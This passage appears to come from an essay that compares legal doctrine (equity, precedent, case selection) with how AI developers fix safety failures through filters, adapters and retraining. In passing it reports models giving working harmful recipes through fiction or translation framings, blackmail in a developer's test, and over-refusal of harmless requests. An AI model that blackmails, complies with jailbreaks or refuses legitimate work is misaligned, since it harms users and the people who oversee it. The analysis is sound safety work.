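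Giving reasons for rules may add little protection against later training that rewards breaking them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that rules with and without reasons held up about equally under such training.

These studies mostly measured harmful behaviour, so they provide little evidence on whether explaining a rule would keep a model from being over-cautious with the novelist. *SpecAlign* (2026) is more encouraging. It generated training examples, including borderline ones, from companies' written rules, and models trained on them followed the rules better without becoming over-cautious. Caputo argues for combining rules with cases, and the results fit that approach better than using either alone.

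### Helping one person without changing the rule

A court can sometimes use equity, a body of law that lets judges depart from strict rules to prevent unfairness, to make an exception for one person without changing the rule. Shahshahani points out that this protects the law as well as the person. In the eviction example, the court could let the tenant who had been in hospital stay in her home and keep the 50-day limit for everyone else.

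The nearest equivalent for a developer is to block one published jailbreak with a narrow filter, or to suspend the account of someone who keeps asking for poison recipes. Neither changes the model, so neither can teach it to distrust fiction. The developer can also reverse either one quickly.

A newer option is a small add-on that adjusts a model's behaviour while it runs. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained such add-ons on text about a set of principles, without showing them any harmful requests. The add-ons made models better at resisting jailbreaks, especially in long conversations. A developer can turn up an add-on's strength to block more attacks, but the model then helps less with harmless requests. The developer could perhaps turn it up only for suspicious accounts, so that most users wouldn't get less help.

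Local remedies are weak against determined people, who can reword a prompt or open another account. They also leave the underlying failure in place. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak, but warn against using it for a broad failure. Blackmail in one test was a sign of a wider gap in safety training, and a narrow fix would have hidden that gap.

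Discretion in individual cases can also affect the general rule. Shahshahani extends the model to trial courts, which have some freedom in deciding the facts. A sympathetic trial judge might find that a tenant was 45 days late when she was really 55 days late. An appeal court that expects this may change its rule to compensate, and the result can be a rule that both courts like less than another they could have had. A company could have the same problem if its reviewers classified requests generously to avoid a policy they disliked, and the policy team responded by making the policy stricter.

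### Waiting for several cases

The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases, and it often waits until lower courts have disagreed about a question, so that by then it can see the problem from several sides. Similarly, an AI developer can collect related failures before training on any of them.

Suppose the first report is about the retired chemist in a story. From that report alone, the developer can't tell whether the model's weakness is fiction, old age or chemistry. The next two reports involve a translation exercise and a table of laboratory hazards, and in both the model again gave a working recipe. The recipe is the only thing all three have in common, so the developer has much less reason to train the model against fiction. Harmless look-alikes would also help by showing which shared features don't matter.

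Software can do some of this comparison. The second search method in abstractive red-teaming describes what the worst requests have in common, then tests requests with only some of those features. If requests for prison survival tools get bad answers with or without a numbered list, the list isn't causing the bad answers.

Grouping the training examples also helps. In an informal research update, a team at Google DeepMind describes teaching Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but together they made the model ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

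The team now checks a whole set of examples before training. A language model searches batches for recurring patterns. The team merges similar patterns, keeps those that appear in more than one batch, and uses a program to count how often each occurs in a larger sample. A developer could use the same check to discover that 400 of its 500 latest safety examples involve fiction and that nearly all of those end in a refusal. Discovering this before training would be much better than hearing about it from novelists after release.

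Waiting lets harm continue. The US Supreme Court can leave a question open for years, but a developer may have to act sooner because a working jailbreak can spread in an afternoon. Courts handle urgent matters with temporary orders that last until they have heard the full case. A developer could similarly block the jailbreak with a narrow filter on the first day and decide weeks later, after seeing more cases, whether to retrain the model.

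### Removing old fixes

Courts can also overrule a precedent that has turned out badly. In a passage Caputo quotes, the US Supreme Court called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command" when it overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. A developer should have even more reason to reconsider old fixes, because a fix for one model's weakness may be unnecessary in the next model and still cause refusals.

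The developer could test an old fix by training a version of the model without it and comparing the two versions' failures and needless refusals. Testing every fix this way would take a lot of compute for a large model with hundreds of them, though removing them in groups would take less. Filters are much easier to test, since the developer can switch one off for a sample of requests. The developer could also give each fix an expiry date, as legislatures sometimes do with laws, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.

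There is little public evidence that developers do this systematically. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for changing individual parts of the company's written rules as it learns from real use. Anthropic loosened the biology filters on Fable 5 within about two months, after they blocked many harmless questions. But changing a document or a filter doesn't undo what a model has learned from earlier examples.

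Kutasov and colleagues describe the clearest case of a developer dropping a training fix. Anthropic trained only two commercial models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of its blackmail test. The next model, Opus 4.5, was not trained on them and still scored zero on the tests. It also misbehaved much less often than Sonnet 4.5 in situations very different from that training. This shows that the fix was no longer needed, but Anthropic had changed too many other things to tell whether removing it caused the improvement.

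Deleting the training examples that show a habit may only partly remove it. The Google DeepMind team found that many of its training answers opened by validating the user's emotions. After the team filtered out those answers and retrained the model, the share of replies that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%. The model had presumably also learned the habit from other data.

Later training can also remove a fix by accident. In one of de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, further training on harmless material erased a safety behaviour but left the model's general ability intact. A test of ability alone would have missed the loss. A developer therefore has to retest old fixes after each round of training, to find the ones the model no longer needs and to check that the others are still in place.
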